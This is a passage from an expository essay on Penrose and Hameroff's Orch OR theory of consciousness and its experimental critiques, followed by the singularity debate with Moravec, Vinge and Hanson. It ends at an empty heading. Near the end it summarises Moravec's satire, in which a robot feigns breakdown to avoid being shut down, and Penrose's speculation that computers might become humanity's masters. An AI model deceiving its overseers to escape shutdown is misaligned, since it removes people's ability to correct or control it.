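The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had already derived the same formula in a different way. E_G is zero when the two states coincide. It grows as they move apart, but only slightly once they no longer overlap. It also grows with mass, so large objects collapse quickly and small ones hardly ever do. For a single carbon nucleus in two separate places, the lifetime is roughly 300,000 years. For a mirror of 10⁻¹² kilograms in an experiment that Penrose and others proposed, it is a few thousandths of a second.

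The formula also requires spreading each particle's mass over some small distance, usually written R₀. If particles were exact points, E_G would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. A smaller R₀ gives a larger E_G and a faster collapse. The choice of R₀ affects both the theory's estimates for the brain and the main experiment physicists have used to test it.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

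Hameroff, who worked at the University of Arizona, suggested where in the brain such collapses might occur. According to the university's *orch or* page, he had proposed in the early 1980s that microtubules work as molecular computers, and in his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* he suggested downloading consciousness into arrays of them. He and Penrose developed the combined theory in the 1990s, according to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), and called it orchestrated objective reduction, or *Orch OR*.

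Microtubules are hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) The wall of each consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, in units about 8 nanometres long. In the 1990s version of the theory, a tubulin can take either of two shapes, and an electron in an oily pocket inside the protein controls the switch. Anaesthetic gases act in pockets of this kind, which was one reason for Hameroff's interest in them. The theory describes a repeating cycle:

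1. Tubulins in many neurons enter a superposition of their two shapes and together carry out a quantum computation.
2. A gel of actin, another structural protein, encloses the microtubules and isolates them from the rest of the cell.
3. Other proteins attached to the microtubules tune the superposition as it develops. This is the "orchestration".
4. When the superposition has lasted for about ħ/E_G, it collapses by objective reduction, and a conscious event occurs.
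5. The shapes that nature selects affect the strength of synapses. The gel liquefies, the microtubules exchange signals with their surroundings, and the cycle starts again.

Penrose held that the selection of shapes was the noncomputable step. He expected one selection to span at least thousands of neurons and adjust many synapses at once.

In 1996 Penrose wrote that there was no direct evidence even for the ordinary, non-quantum signalling along microtubules that Hameroff's group had proposed, and that finding quantum coherence in them was even more important. A system is coherent while the parts of its superposition keep the exact relations that a quantum computation depends on. He agreed with the reviewer Stanley Klein that it would be extraordinarily difficult to maintain coherence across many separate neurons, although he thought it must somehow have come about in nature. Some people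 had told him that microtubules already had a known purpose, as tracks for moving materials around cells. He answered that one structure can serve two purposes, as an elephant's trunk does in breathing and picking things up.

### How many tubulins make a conscious event?

In *Orchestrated reduction of quantum coherence in brain microtubules* (1996), Hameroff and Penrose estimated how many tubulins would have to take part in an event that develops over half a second. This is about the delay that Benjamin Libet's experiments had suggested between a weak stimulus and the awareness of it. One can reproduce the size of their answer in a few lines:

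1. For a lifetime of 0.5 seconds, E_G must be ħ divided by 0.5 seconds, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules.
2. Treat the protein as a collection of carbon nuclei, each with a mass m of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms and a radius r of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If a nucleus shifts by about its own size, it contributes roughly Gm²/r, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules.
3. A tubulin unit has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei, so it contributes about 10⁻⁴³ joules.
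4. Dividing the first energy by the third gives about 2 × 10⁹ tubulins.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give the figure as 10⁹ tubulins, which they convert to about 1,000 neurons by assuming that a tenth of the tubulin in each becomes coherent.

Step 2 matters most. Hameroff and Penrose also considered treating each half of the tubulin unit as a smooth ball that shifts by a tenth of its radius. This gives a much smaller energy because the mass is much less concentrated, so a collapse would need far more tubulins. They based the estimate on nuclei because these give the fastest collapse.

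The half-second is also an input to the calculation. For a 25-millisecond event, which would match the brain's 40-hertz rhythms, the number of tubulins rises to 2 × 10¹⁰. Hameroff and Penrose later used this version, but with about 10⁹ tubulins in a neuron rather than the 10⁷ implied by the earlier figures. They kept the total at around 20,000 neurons by assuming that about one tubulin in a thousand takes part. The formula therefore links the duration of a conscious event to the number of neurons involved, but it can't predict either without assumed values for the other and for the fraction of each neuron's tubulin that takes part. The result is a plausible number of neurons, which is to the theory's credit, but Hameroff and Penrose had a good deal of freedom in choosing the inputs.

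### Early criticism from philosophy and neuroscience

The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland published the best-known early critique, "Gaps in Penrose's Toilings", in 1995. They argued that each step in Penrose's reasoning, from Gödel's theorem to noncomputable physics and from there to microtubules, was weak, and that the whole chain was therefore weaker still. One of their biological arguments was that patients who take colchicine for gout stay conscious, even though the drug breaks up microtubules.

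Penrose and Hameroff replied that the critique was highly misleading and in some important respects factually wrong. Penrose answered the points about logic and physics, and Hameroff those about biology. Hameroff argued that little colchicine gets from the blood into the brain, and that the microtubules in neurons are more stable than those in most other cells. This removes the gout patients as a counterexample, but it is not evidence that microtubules do what the theory requires.

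In her *Times Higher Education* article *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, Churchland pointed out that neuroscience also could not yet explain how people remember a joke or learn to type. She applauded Penrose and Hameroff's boldness and did not object to their theory merely because it was strange, but after examining its details she preferred to put her hopes in cognitive neuroscience.

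### Tegmark's calculation and the reply

A superposition is useful for computing only while its surroundings carry away no information about which state the system is in. If a speck of dust in water were in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first water molecule to bounce off it would move away differently depending on where the speck was, and the superposition would then be gone for practical purposes. Physicists call this *decoherence*. Orch OR requires it to be slower than objective reduction; otherwise the surroundings would end the quantum computation before gravity could. Many physicists thought such slow decoherence unlikely, because the inside of a living cell is warm, wet and crowded.

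Tegmark (1999) quantified this doubt in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*. He first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) would be both inside and outside the cell membrane, which is around 10 nanometres thick. Collisions with other ions or with water molecules would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even without collisions, forces from more distant ions would destroy it in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

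For microtubules he took over a model in which a kink, a moving boundary between two directions of electrical polarisation, travels along the tube. He supposed the kink to be in two places at once and calculated how quickly a single nearby ion would decohere it. In the notation of his critics, the formula is

τ ≈ 4πε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy at body temperature, q is the charge of an electron, N is the number of such charges in the kink, s is the distance between the kink's two positions, and ε₀ is a constant of electromagnetism. The more charge a superposition contains and the further apart its two positions are, the sooner it decoheres. Tegmark calculated a decoherence time of about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, more than ten orders of magnitude longer, so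 on this estimate the brain is a classical system.

Hameroff and his colleagues replied that nobody had proposed that such a kink was in superposition. In Orch OR, individual tubulins are in a superposition of two states, and Hagan and colleagues redid the calculation with new values for that superposition.

| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | A kink in a microtubule | The states of individual tubulins |
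| Separation of the two versions | At least 24 nanometres | About the size of an atomic nucleus |
| Electrical effect on nearby ions | That of about 1,000 electron charges | That of a dipole, whose positive and negative charges largely cancel |
| Weakening by the surrounding medium | Not included | A factor of 10 |
| Time to decoherence | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

The new result is eight or nine orders of magnitude longer, and the smaller separation accounts for about seven of them. Hagan and colleagues were right that Tegmark's kink is not Penrose and Hameroff's model, but their choice of separation is hard to justify. When a protein changes shape, its atoms move by about a tenth of a nanometre. Hagan and colleagues quote an estimate that the change in tubulin shifts its mass by a tenth of the radius of one of the protein's two halves, which is tens of thousands of times the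 size of a nucleus. If the ions outside respond to that movement, most of the seven orders of magnitude disappear. If the nuclei move only by their own width, it is unclear how the two states could differ enough to affect a synapse.

Even 10⁻⁴ seconds is too short for an event that lasts 25 milliseconds, let alone half a second. Hagan and colleagues argued that the actin gel might keep ions away from a whole bundle of microtubules, making the nearest ions about ten times more distant. This would extend the coherence time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. They also suggested that the cell's energy supply could maintain coherence, as pumping does in a laser. Nobody had measured any of these possible mechanisms sustaining a superposition in a microtubule.

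They also objected, more generally, that τ in Tegmark's formula becomes shorter as the temperature falls, whereas experimenters cool quantum devices to protect them. In 2004 *Quantum Models of Mind* claimed that this objection was itself mistaken about the range of temperatures to which the calculation applies.

Tegmark also had an argument that did not depend on how microtubules work. If different conscious experiences go with different patterns of firing neurons, as most neuroscientists believe, then any quantum process that helps to produce an experience has to interact with neurons. The neurons decohere almost immediately, and the quantum process decoheres with them. Orch OR places the collapse before the neurons respond, so it can avoid this problem, but only if the isolation during each cycle is nearly perfect. The argument did not trouble Stapp, who wrote in *The importance of quantum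 decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which reuses Tegmark's title, that his own theory assumes strong decoherence in the brain and does not use the effects that quantum computers depend on.

### The chemistry of tubulin

Whatever the decoherence time, a tubulin can act as a qubit only if it has two states and can switch between them. In 2009 Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues argued in *Physical Review E* that it can't do this in the way the theory required. The known changes in tubulin's shape accompany the splitting of GTP, a molecule that supplies energy, and switching shapes at the necessary rate would use far more energy than a cell could provide. The electrons in the protein's ring-shaped groups of atoms could not serve as the switch either, because they are spread around the whole ring and have no two separate positions to move between.

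The same year, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues examined Fröhlich condensation, a process in which energy fed to many vibrating molecules collects in a single shared vibration. Supporters of Orch OR had hoped this process would keep tubulins coherent. Reimers and colleagues concluded that a weak form might occur in living things, but that the coherent form cannot be reached under biological conditions.

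Hameroff and Penrose (2014) restated the theory with tubulin states that involve electric or magnetic dipoles and no longer require the whole protein to change shape, which avoids the energy problem. But electrons are too light to cause gravitational collapse in the time available, so the theory still needs atomic nuclei to shift by about their own width.

### The search for radiation from collapse

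No one has yet tested the collapse formula directly. A direct test would require putting something fairly heavy into a superposition and keeping it isolated long enough for gravity to collapse it. Experimenters have put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre across, but the atoms are much too light. They have also put the joint vibrations of some 10¹⁶ carbon atoms into superposition, but only for about 10⁻¹² seconds. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for a side effect instead. Random collapses would jostle particles slightly, causing charged particles to give off radiation. This should happen in all matter, so the experimenters did not need to prepare a superposition.

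The team put a germanium crystal, 8 centimetres wide and 8 long, inside copper and lead shielding in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under rock that blocks almost all cosmic rays. Over about 62 days the detector recorded 576 events in the chosen energy range. A simulation of known radioactive sources had predicted 506. The team found no convincing sign of collapse radiation in the difference and used the figures to set a limit.

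The expected number of extra events is 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ / R₀³, with R₀ in metres. Penrose had proposed that R₀ should be the quantum spread of a particle's position. For the nuclei in this crystal, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, so the formula gives more than 140,000 extra events. To fit the data, R₀ must be greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

The prediction of radiation, however, comes from Diósi, who, unlike Penrose, had added a mathematical description of random collapse to the formula for the lifetime, τ ≈ ħ/E_G. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's dynamics with Penrose's value for R₀, but did not test the formula by itself. Diósi and other members of the original team co-wrote the paper. Diósi's model remains possible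 with a larger R₀, although later searches have raised the minimum. Data from XENONnT, a dark matter detector, now show that R₀ must be above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The limits are weaker if the random jostling contains little energy at high frequencies.

The consequences for Orch OR depend on which theory of collapse it uses. If it uses Diósi's, its estimate of the number of tubulins fails. Spreading each nucleus over 5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres and then shifting it by a few times 10⁻¹⁵ metres produces two mass distributions that almost coincide. E_G is then tiny, so an event of 25 milliseconds needs 4 × 10²³ tubulins, according to a 2022 calculation by Diósi, several members of the Gran Sasso team and the physicist Maaneli Derakhshani. That many tubulins would require 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, as many as in about four million human brains.

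McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, accepted the calculation but noted that nobody had advocated this version of the theory, since Diósi's collapses are gradual and Penrose's are instantaneous. Penrose avoids the radiation by supposing that a collapse acts backwards in time, so that the particle was always roughly where it ends up and never receives a jolt. McQueen found this idea interesting but said it lacks exact mathematical details. He thought it reasonable for Penrose to wait for better concepts, because the existing exact models of collapse also have difficulties. Until someone works the idea out, Penrose's version of Orch OR makes almost no testable predictions about collapse apart from the superposition's lifetime.

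### Light and energy in microtubules

Researchers have also looked for quantum effects in microtubules themselves, mainly in the amino acid tryptophan, which absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. Each tubulin contains several tryptophans, so a microtubule holds a large, regular network of them. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in such networks at room temperature. Superradiance occurs when many molecules share a single packet of energy and emit it together, faster than any of them would alone. The team calculated that very large networks should show strong superradiance, and found that microtubules in solution re-emit a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorb than separate tubulins do.

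This is evidence against the claim that quantum effects of any size are impossible in warm biological material. It falls well short of what Orch OR requires, because the shared energy lasts for a tiny fraction of a second and involves no superposition of masses for gravity to act on. In 1996 Penrose commented on a similar case, a prediction by Mari Jibu and colleagues of superradiance from ordered water inside microtubules. He considered their model well founded but wrote that the effect, though necessarily quantum, was not, as it stood, the kind of quantum coherence his argument needs.

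*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes a related experiment, which measured how far the energy of absorbed light travels between tryptophans in microtubules with and without anaesthetics. The energy moved an average of 6.6 nanometres in untreated microtubules, 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. So anaesthetics interfere with a process in microtubules that depends on quantum physics. But these distances are all shorter than a single tubulin unit, whereas a conscious event in Orch OR needs coherence across a billion of them. The experimenters attributed the reduction to a change in how strongly the surrounding material screens electrical forces, and any substance that binds in the right place might cause such a change.

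### Anaesthetised rats

Anaesthetics matter to Orch OR because they abolish consciousness while many other brain functions continue. Anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in oil are usually more potent, a pattern called the Meyer–Overton correlation. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* argues that decades of work on receptors and ion channels have not produced a unified explanation of how anaesthetics work, and that the oily regions of tubulin could provide one. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, researchers have so far shown the correlation for quantum effects in tubulin only in computer models.

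Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tried a more direct test. If isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by acting on microtubules, a drug that binds to microtubules might interfere with it. The team injected male rats either with epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, or with the same solution without the drug. They then gave the rats air containing 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long each rat took to stop turning over when placed on its back. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the experiment, reports in *Conscious active inference II* that the rats took 69 seconds longer on average after receiving the drug. The difference was 1.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this type.

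Surgical patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy were also slightly resistant to anaesthesia, and a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the rat result with other drugs that act on microtubules. It is therefore reasonable to think that microtubules play some part in how isoflurane works.

But nothing in these experiments was specifically quantum. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials and maintain their structure, so a drug that stabilises microtubules could change how a neuron responds to an anaesthetic in many ordinary ways. One possible route involves tau, a protein that helps hold microtubules together. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* cites a study in which mice showed a chemical change in tau an hour after receiving the anaesthetic sevoflurane, but not a day later. Researchers have linked such changes to unstable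 microtubules without invoking quantum coherence. Failing to turn over is also only an indirect sign of losing consciousness.

The 2026 review proposes a better test. Researchers would announce their methods and predictions in advance, measure energy transfer in microtubules under several anaesthetics at different doses, and see whether each one weakens the transfer in proportion to its potency. A positive result would make it much more plausible that this energy transfer is involved in anaesthesia, but it would not show whether the coherence lasts as long and extends as far as Orch OR requires.

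### From quantum effects to noncomputable ones

In the best case for Hameroff and Penrose, future experiments would show that tubulins remain in superposition for half a second across a thousand neurons and collapse after the time ħ/E_G that Penrose predicted. The brain would then contain a quantum computer of an unfamiliar kind. If its collapses followed the usual probabilities, a Turing machine could still calculate everything about its behaviour except which random results occur. Gravitational collapse does not have to involve anything noncomputable, since in Diósi's model it is purely random. Penrose saw no conflict between that model and his own ideas, but he would have to add the noncomputable part to it.

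If collapses in a mathematician's brain are to help with a question that no program can settle, the addition must make their results depend in some way on the correct answer. The results would then have to depart systematically from the probabilities of standard quantum mechanics, at least in conditions like those in the brain. None of the experiments on microtubules or collapse radiation looked for such a departure, and Penrose has not proposed a law that specifies it. Even if someone found one, Maudlin's point about finite output would apply to the results, so the case for noncomputability would have to come from a successful physical theory with noncomputable laws.

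Penrose thought he had good reasons for objective reduction that were independent of Gödel. The conflict between superposition and general relativity is a real problem that physicists with no interest in consciousness also work on. But those reasons support a theory of collapse without showing that collapse is noncomputable. The Gödelian argument, in turn, would be no weaker if Orch OR turned out to be wrong about microtubules, since Penrose could look for the noncomputable process somewhere else.

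## The objection in the singularity debate, 1988 to 2005

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. He predicted that robots would reach what he called human equivalence in about forty years. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) wrote that Moravec felt quite certain that new forms of life would soon become as complex as people. Penrose reviewed the same book a year later and applied his objection to Moravec's forty-year forecast.

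### Moravec's forty years

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which is really an outlying part of the brain. The retina picks out edges and movement, much as a robot's vision program does, so he could estimate how much computing its work requires. He put this at about 10⁹ calculations a second. He then multiplied by roughly 10⁴ to allow for the size of the whole brain:

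10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ calculations a second

This was about a thousand times the power of the most powerful computers of the time, and a million times that of the computers used in robotics research. Growth by a factor of a million in forty years means doubling every two years, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Computers had already been improving at about that rate for decades.

The multiplication makes sense only if the rest of the brain does the same kind of thing as the retina, and Penrose denied that it does.

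### Penrose on the robot takeover

Penrose (1990), in *Matter Over Mind*, his review for The New York Review of Books, wrote that the future of civilisation depended on whether human thought is nothing but computation. If it is, computers will eventually take over even the activities that now need human intelligence, and will ultimately become our masters. If it isn't, he expected them always to remain subservient. He complained that Moravec treated the first answer as almost a foregone conclusion, and set out three positions that a reasonable person might hold:

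- Thinking is computation, and anything that carries out the right computation is conscious, even a system of cogs and wheels.
- Computation does not produce consciousness, but a computer could still simulate a brain and control a robot just as a person would. This was the view of Searle, whose Chinese room was meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding.
- The brain's action has noncomputational ingredients, so a computer of the present kind could not even simulate it adequately. This was Penrose's own view.

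(In the opening chapter of *Shadows of the Mind* he labelled these positions A, B and C, and added a fourth, D, that science cannot explain awareness at all.)

Penrose thought that if the first position is correct, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", although forty years might be too short and too little was known about the brain to give such extrapolations much weight. If the second is correct, computers could still overtake people, conceivably within the forty years, and insentient robots would then rule over conscious beings, a prospect Penrose called dismal. People would stay in charge only if the third position is correct.

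Penrose therefore accepted that an argument against conscious machines does not rule out a takeover by unconscious ones. To rule one out, he needed the stronger claim that computers will never achieve genuine understanding, insight or intelligence, however fast they become, and the assumption that nothing without genuine understanding could escape human control. Later in the New York Review of Books article, he discussed Moravec's suggestion that computer viruses might mutate and evolve by natural selection, and found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust such a process. But a virus doesn't understand anything, so this danger exists on all three positions.

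Some of Penrose's other criticisms had nothing to do with Gödel. Moravec had compared the robots of the 1950s to bacteria and those of the 1980s to spiders. Penrose pointed out that nobody asks a spider to do scientific calculations, and that a general-purpose computer able to do everything a spider does could also do vastly more, so a computer "equivalent" to a spider in Moravec's sense would have to be enormously superior to one. This is a good reason to distrust the word, but it doesn't make the forecast any less alarming, because by the same reasoning a computer that had only just become equivalent to a person would already be far ahead in other respects.

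Moravec had also imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one piece at a time. At each stage the patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation, and should notice no difference. Penrose replied that the patient might notice nothing because their awareness was gradually disappearing, until none was left. This is a serious objection to relying on the patient's judgement, but it concerns whether the person survives the operation, not what the computer could do afterwards.

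### Replies in the nanotechnology newsgroup

Some readers of sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group about molecular-scale machines, hoped to have this operation themselves. Josh Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, described himself as a candidate. In January 1990 he posted *MY review of Penrose*, about *The Emperor's New Mind*. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography, had recently reviewed the book in the same group. Hall agreed with Merkle that Penrose was intellectually honest but, unlike Merkle, thought the book was worth reading.

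Hall called Penrose's mistake the "superhuman human" fallacy. Gödel had shown that a formal system can't be both complete and consistent, but Hall wrote that the human mind is neither. His example of a statement that people can't decide was the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). This is a poor example, because the liar sentence seems to have no truth value, whereas the Gödel sentence of a consistent system is true. The fallacy's name is more apt, because Penrose's argument requires mathematicians who could in principle correct all their mistakes. Turing and Dennett had objected to giving people this advantage over machines.

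Hall recommended the book to nanotechnologists for its physics. Chemists can rely on probabilities because they work with so many molecules, but a molecular computer might malfunction if its individual parts behaved unpredictably. Exactly when a quantum superposition collapses could therefore matter to engineers. Hall had heard the physicist John Bell express an intuition about collapse similar to Penrose's, and he bet that Penrose was a better guide to quantum gravity than to AI. He stressed that none of this had anything to do with consciousness.

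When the review of Moravec appeared, Hall told the group that he could live with Penrose's hypothesis because it was testable: "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong". Lovejoy (1990), writing from AT&T Paradyne, replied that evolution had designed a brain and that he knew of no law of nature that would stop engineers from using the same physical processes. Hall added a note to the message pointing out that Penrose had allowed for this.

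Lovejoy also questioned the test. Behaviour is observable but consciousness isn't, so people might build machines that act exactly like conscious beings and never find out that the machines weren't conscious. Hall answered, correctly, that Penrose had denied computers intelligence as well as consciousness, and he argued that intelligence can be tested. But a failure to build intelligent machines by a given date wouldn't show that Penrose was right, since it could have many other causes. A success would refute the practical prediction, though a Gödelian could still say that idealised mathematicians can do something more.

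### Vinge's world without a singularity

Vinge used the word "singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress, after which he thought existing methods of prediction would fail. He took the mechanism from Good's intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs still better ones. The writer Charles Platt had told him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a date that kept moving later, Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

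Vinge thought self-aware machines would require more than fast hardware. Writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so he expected such machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. Until then, he expected critics of machine intelligence to "have good press". Both Vinge and Penrose expected the AI of the early 1990s to fall well short of people, so its shortcomings were not evidence for either side.

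When Vinge asks whether the singularity can be avoided, he refers to the "widely respected arguments" of Penrose and Searle against the practicality of machine sapience, but he doesn't explain the arguments or try to refute them. He describes a workshop on building a thinking machine, held in August 1992 by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in nonbiological material and that algorithms are central to minds. Vinge admits that one could have guessed this from the workshop's title. Their agreement is evidence that Penrose was far from persuading people in the field, but not that they had an answer to him.

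The participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does:

- A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain.
- Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years.
- Another minority thought that a single neuron might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as 10¹⁰.

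Vinge's source for the last view was a paper on "cytoskeletal automata" by Steen Rasmussen, Hameroff and other colleagues. The citation brought Hameroff's microtubules into the singularity debate as ordinary computers that made the brain harder to match, with no mention of quantum collapse or noncomputability. If microtubules did work this way, computing power would have to double about 33 times to match the brain, which at one doubling every two years would happen in the late 2050s. In Penrose's version, no number of doublings would help.

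Vinge wrote that if neurons are that powerful, or if Penrose or Searle is right, there might never be a singularity. Each generation of hardware is more complex than the last, and he thought that people would need machines to take over more of the design work. If nobody could automate this work, the hardware trend would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers but be unable to improve them much further. Signal processing might become so good that digital devices seemed analogue, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought that people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

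Searle's argument doesn't imply a world without a singularity. If an unconscious program can simulate a brain, it can simulate one that designs computer chips, and runaway improvement can begin without any machine becoming conscious. Penrose had recognized this in his review of Moravec. Penrose's argument fits Vinge's scenario better, but only if designing hardware requires the noncomputable kind of understanding, and much of the work might not. Processor speeds did stop rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but mainly because of heat. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip, and design software did a growing share of the work. The sign Vinge had described of a world without a singularity therefore did not appear. This counts against holding both Penrose's view and Vinge's idea of what would follow from it, but it can't show which of the two was wrong.

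Vinge also had less need than Moravec to refute Penrose, because the Gödelian argument does not rule out superhuman intelligence that includes a human brain. He thought improving human intelligence with computers was probably a much easier route than building superhuman intelligence from nothing, since the hardest problems of development have already been solved in people. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he suggested letting people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams.

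### Moravec's robot

Moravec answered Penrose in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992), which a library association printed in a conference volume, and in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a satirical review of *Shadows of the Mind* for *PSYCHE*. In the book's long dialogue, a man named Albert Imperator tells a robot about a true sentence that its society of robots can never certify. The robot becomes unhinged, and he shuts it down. In Moravec's sequel, the robot has only been pretending. Imperator takes off a mask and turns out to be Penrose, who is working on a 25,000-page rebuttal. The grateful robots have kept him alive for many years.

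The robot argues that it can assert the sentence as well as Penrose can, because it has its own system for certifying proofs, separate from its society's. When Penrose says that this system must have a Gödel sentence too, the robot offers him "Penrose must err to believe this sentence", the same device that Whiteley had used against Lucas. The robot adds that Penrose has never really understood the sentence about the robots either. The robots' program grew through decades of machine learning and is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Its Gödel sentence is even longer, so Penrose knows it only by a name and a recipe for constructing it. The robots have scanned his brain and have a model of him that predicts what he is about to say.

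In his 1996 reply, Penrose complained that Moravec and others had made his argument sound more ridiculous by turning it into a claim about one person's private algorithm. He had meant the methods of proof that mathematicians share. This is a fair response to the joke about believing a sentence, but it doesn't address the length of the program, since an algorithm for the whole community could easily be longer and harder to understand than one for a single member.

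Moravec's most original suggestion was that inconsistency can be useful. His example was a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry. One part of it reasoned from the axioms. Another part drew diagrams numerically and measured them, and if a statement was false in the diagram, the program stopped trying to prove it. Because of rounding errors, equal lengths sometimes came out unequal, and the same figure could give different results when constructed differently. The program still proved far more with the diagrams than it could have without them.

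Moravec's example shows how a fallible guide can help a reasoner, and human intuition may well work similarly. But the program he describes uses its diagrams only to choose which proofs to attempt. A rounding error could make it miss a true theorem but not accept a false one. The theorems it printed could still be consistent, so the Gödelian argument would still apply to them. Penrose had drawn the same distinction between mathematicians' fallible search for ideas and their finished proofs.

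The robot also reports that some robots are Platonists who believe in many incompatible mathematical worlds, and that a Gödel sentence is true in some of these and false in others. This is partly right, because if F is consistent, logicians can describe a structure that satisfies the axioms of F but in which G(F) is false. But such a structure contains extra "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these serves as a proof that nobody could write down. G(F) is still true for the ordinary whole numbers, which are the ones Penrose's argument concerned. Penrose thought that the robot, if it spoke for its author, was denying that there is an ideal standard of mathematical truth.

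Moravec's robot also makes a historical claim, comparing Penrose to Bishop Samuel Wilberforce, the Victorian opponent of Darwin. It says that people blame the advocate when someone without much reputation fails to defend an attractive position, but begin to suspect the position when someone of the highest reputation fails. Penrose's failed defense of human superiority therefore led the world to accept that superhuman minds were on the way, the robot claims.

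This was a prediction written as fiction, and nobody knows whether Penrose changed his mind in this way. It would also be a weak reason to do so. A brilliant person's failure to prove something may raise doubts that a proof exists, but it gives little support to the opposite conclusion. Moravec's fictional Penrose says as much himself, "Popularity is not proof." The robot gives a better reason when it mentions that AI researchers kept improving their systems on ever faster computers. Moravec expected the machines themselves to settle the matter.

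### The discussion of 1998

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay from science-fiction writers, researchers and others who thought about the far future. Several believed that machines would reach human intelligence, or assumed it for the sake of argument, but disagreed with Vinge about what would happen next.

Hanson discussed a common picture of the intelligence explosion, in which an engineer works on making itself 1 per cent smarter, then does so again, and so on. Suppose that the first improvement takes a year, and that each later one takes less time in proportion to how much smarter the engineer has become. The total time in years is

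1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101

so intelligence would become infinite after 101 years. But this assumes that every improvement is equally hard. If each is 1 per cent harder than the one before, it always takes a year, and the result is steady growth of 1 per cent a year. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down.

Hanson thought that difficulty usually does rise, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades, but hardware had not improved any faster, because design tasks had become harder too. He also rejected Vinge's view that progress would stop without superhuman intelligence. Groups of people already manage systems too complicated for any one of them to understand, and he saw no reason why such groups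 should reach a limit. If he was right, a world in which Penrose's objection held would continue to grow as usual.

Another contributor expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even very fast thinkers would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and cooperate with slower people and organisations. This contributor was sure that human-level AI would arrive but sceptical that it would lead immediately to something far more intelligent. Among the people to whom Vinge had presented the idea, far more apparently doubted that human-level AI would arrive than doubted the jump beyond it. That is the best direct evidence that Penrose's question still mattered to the wider audience in 1998, but it is one person's impression and doesn't explain why people doubted that human-level AI was possible. They may have read Penrose or Searle, or just noticed how little the computers of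 1998 could do.

A third dispute was about whether the world after the singularity would be as unknowable as Vinge claimed. One contributor argued that people could at least work out what a superhuman machine could not do. It could not send signals faster than light, for example, and no algorithm would let it classify every topological space (roughly, sort all possible shapes into types). Penrose had used uncomputability results to argue that people can do something machines can't. This contributor used one to show a limit on even a superhuman machine, and nobody claimed that humans could solve the problem.

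The closest argument to Penrose's objection was a warning against relying on faster hardware. One contributor wrote that if researchers can model an insect's intelligence and then get computers a million times faster, they will have "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge had made a similar remark about speeding up the mind of a dog. But the contributor concluded that AI needed better design methods and that researchers should start developing them.

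### Who used Penrose, and for what?

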